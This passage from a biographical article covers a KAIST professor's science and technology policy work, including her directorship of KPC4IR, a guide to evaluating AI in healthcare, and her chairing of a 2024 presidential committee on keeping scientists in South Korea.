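Kim's work on new technologies grew alongside KAIST's ties with the World Economic Forum, the Swiss organisation that holds the annual Davos meeting. According to KAST, she was a member of one of the Forum's Global Future Councils from August 2016 to August 2018. Each council is a group of outside experts who advise the Forum on one subject. One council in those years dealt with AI and robotics, but KAST does not say which one Kim joined, so her membership is not evidence of work on AI.

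The Forum and KAIST held a roundtable in October 2017, while Kim was on the council, and exchanged a letter of intent. KAIST's Fourth Industrial Revolution Intelligence Center (FIRIC) also agreed to run pilot projects with the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which works with governments and companies on rules for new technologies. KAIST's examples of these projects are blockchain (a shared digital ledger) and precision medicine (which fits treatment to a patient's genes and circumstances). KAIST names Kim as the contact for FIRIC, so she was probably involved in the agreement.

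On 10 December 2019, KAIST opened the Korea Policy Center for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (KPC4IR) as an affiliate of the Forum's centre. An Asia Economy personnel notice lists Kim as its head from 1 March 2020. It is unclear who ran it before then. She was still director in August 2021, but the date she left is uncertain. KAIST lists the directorship among posts she "has held", while GESDA's undated biography calls her the current director. Her present job, running the International Office, is not an AI post. The July 2026 appointments published by 박 list another professor as head of both KAIST's AI college and its AI research institute.

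KPC4IR studies the social and economic effects of new technologies, tries out policy frameworks with the Forum and the South Korean government, and holds seminars with lawmakers. It can persuade officials but cannot make rules. KAIST also gives it the political aim of moving national policy towards a focus "not just on regulation but also promotion".

That is a strange aim for AI, because the government was already promoting it. Korean AI policy had concentrated on growth since about 2016, and officials worried that early regulation would stifle the industry. The government published its first strategy to deal directly with AI's effects on society in December 2019, the month the centre opened. The ethical standards that followed a year later were voluntary, and one stated purpose was to avoid constraining research and industrial growth. Kim's centre then produced a guide that focused more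 on checking AI than on promoting it.

### A guide to AI in healthcare

The centre worked on the guide for about a year with two partners: the Institute for the Public Understanding of Risk (IPUR) at the National University of Singapore, and Sense about Science, a British charity that promotes sound evidence. The pandemic had sped up the use of AI in medicine and left less time to test it. IPUR's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Support Healthcare Decisions* (2021) is for patients, journalists, doctors and policymakers, and assumes no technical knowledge. It offers them three main questions about any medical AI system:

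- What data did its developers use?
- What does it assume about patients and disease?
- How much weight can a medical decision put on it?

One of the guide's examples is a German system for spotting skin cancer. In a test against 58 dermatologists from several countries, the system was better at identifying suspicious marks. But its developers had trained and checked it mainly on pictures of fair-skinned people from the US, Australia and Europe, so the result is weak evidence of how well it works on darker skin. The guide presents this as a gap people should know about, especially in the many East and Southeast Asian countries with multiracial populations, and not as a reason to dismiss the system.

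Data can also leave out part of the problem. If developers use only medical records to predict who will relapse after recovering from alcohol addiction, they may miss unemployment as a cause. They will also miss people who avoid doctors.

A system that does well in development can still cause trouble in a clinic. Google Health's software for detecting eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the images nurses took because their quality was too low, and staff had to retake them. Singapore's contact-tracing app needed 50–70% of the population to download it to be effective, but about 30% had done so by June 2020, three months after launch. Many Singaporeans saw it as surveillance. The government reached 70% only by also handing out a separate device that did the same job.

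The guide's most useful argument is that public debate about medical AI focuses too much on privacy and too little on reliability. IPUR and its partners point out that few people would trust a technology tested on ten people just because the developers had kept the participants' data safe. They reduce reliability to five checks: the data's source, its fitness for the purpose, the stated limits and assumptions, bias, and real-world testing.

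Kim gave her reasons for the project when the centre presented the guide at an international data-mining conference on 15 August 2021. Kim Bong-su reports in *Korean Researchers Present World's First AI Medical Research 'Guidelines'* that she said public discussion of such questions would "raise the capabilities of AI technology while establishing trustworthy standards". Ang's *New guide for AI use in healthcare published in South Korea* quotes a longer statement in English, in which she said the technology would develop to meet people's "critical demands for safety and precision in healthcare services". She was relying on public pressure to make developers and officials expect questions about how well a system works and prepare good answers.

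Companies don't have to answer patients' questions. The writers partly address this by expecting more of whoever buys AI for a health service, who should be confident of knowing the answers. This is a more practical safeguard because a hospital can refuse to buy a system if the seller won't explain how it was tested.

KAIST called the guide the world's first on AI in healthcare "for society". This is true at most in a narrow sense, because the World Health Organization had published guidance on the ethics and governance of AI for health in June 2021, though mainly for governments, developers and health services. The guide also carelessly compares the weekend the company BenevolentAI needed to identify a possible COVID-19 drug with the eight years of conventional drug discovery. BenevolentAI had found a new use for an existing arthritis drug, which is a much smaller task than discovering a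 new one.

The centre consulted hospitals, research institutes and VUNO, a South Korean medical AI company. The guide uses VUNO's software for estimating children's bone age as an example. The description is neutral, but readers of a guide about asking hard questions should know of the connection.

The guide is dated in one important way, because it was written with single-purpose software in mind, such as programs that read scans. It predicted that AI would support doctors rather than replace them in the near future, but many people now put medical questions directly to general-purpose chatbots. The first of the three questions is much harder to answer for these chatbots because their developers publish little about the training data.

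It is unclear how much of the text is Kim's own. She spoke for the project as director, but dozens of specialists could have shaped the text, since the centre drew on experts from at least four countries. The text is still the only substantial work on AI that can be tied to her by name.

### The committee on scientists' careers

Kim's most prominent science policy post was chair of a special committee on science and technology under President Yoon Suk-yeol. The Presidential Committee on National Integration, which advises the president on reducing social divisions, launched the special committee on 21 March 2024. The special committee had 14 members from universities, industry and research.

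Its task was to find ways to keep scientists and engineers in South Korea, where young people were avoiding science degrees and researchers were leaving for jobs abroad. It started when relations between scientists and the government were poor, as the government had just cut its research budget for 2024 by about 15%.

At the launch, Kim said scientists should be able to immerse themselves in "creative and challenging research" and so contribute to society, and that this would take more than "material support and economic incentives" (The Asia Business Daily, *National Integration Committee Launches Special Task Force for Science and Technology Collaboration*). This fits her 2022 criticism of time-bound research assessment, since a higher salary doesn't make a risky project safer for a scientist who has to show results on a fixed schedule.

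The committee presented its proposals on 14 August 2024. The Asia Business Daily's *National Integration Committee* describes these main ones:

- Larger monthly stipends for graduate students who work on government research projects, and a programme in which young scientists run their own research from start to finish.
- A legal status of "researcher" for postdocs at universities, to make their jobs more secure.
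- Stable budgets for basic research, regular surveys of researchers' human rights, and a service to match start-ups that have technical problems with scientists who could help.
- Money to recruit scientists from abroad, a faster route to permanent residency and citizenship for them, and more freedom to hold posts in universities, institutes and companies at the same time.

Much of this was material support, though the legal status for postdocs goes beyond that. A government can cut a stipend in the next budget, but it would need the National Assembly to remove a status written into law. The stipend goes to students on government projects, so a student whose project had lost its funding might get nothing. The call for stable basic research budgets is close to the subject of Kim's 2014 article on research funding in recessions.

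At the August presentation, Kim Myung-ja, an adviser to the parent committee who also chaired KAIST's board, called for changes in how the country trains talent, but also for more efficient research spending and more commercial use of the results. These aims can conflict with support for basic research, which often has no commercial use for many years and may be the first thing a government cuts when it looks for efficiency.

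Kim's committee could only advise. Ministries were to help revise its proposals, and Yoon was to give final confirmation. After he declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. It is unclear which proposals he had confirmed by then, or how many the ministries carried out.

### Other committees and advice

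GESDA lists three more committees on which Kim served for the science ministry: the National Science & Technology Vision Committee, the National R&D Evaluation Review Committee, and an advisory committee for the five-year plan on the science and engineering workforce. Judging by their names, the first dealt with long-term goals and the second with how the government evaluates the research it funds. The workforce committee was only advisory, as its title shows, and its subject overlapped with that of the committee she chaired in 2024. GESDA does not give dates for any of the three or say whether the other two could make binding decisions. Outside science policy, she sat on a government committee on gender equality in universities.

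She has also worked for groups that try to influence the government from outside. She chaired the Fourth Industrial Revolution Network of the Korea Federation of Science and Technology Associations, which represents the country's scientific societies. She also chaired the long-term policy planning committee of the equivalent federation of women's associations, and KAST lists her as director of its policy institute from January 2019. The Coalition for Citizen Science and Society, a non-profit that works to involve the public in science, elected her as one of its representatives. The network is the closest of these to AI, but "Fourth Industrial Revolution" covers many technologies, so the network's name alone doesn't show how much it dealt with AI.

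According to KAIST, Kim has advised the World Bank, the African Development Bank, the World Health Organization, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and several UN bodies on the governance of new technologies and on aid for science in poorer countries. KAIST does not say which organisations she advised on which topic, or whether any of the advice was about AI.
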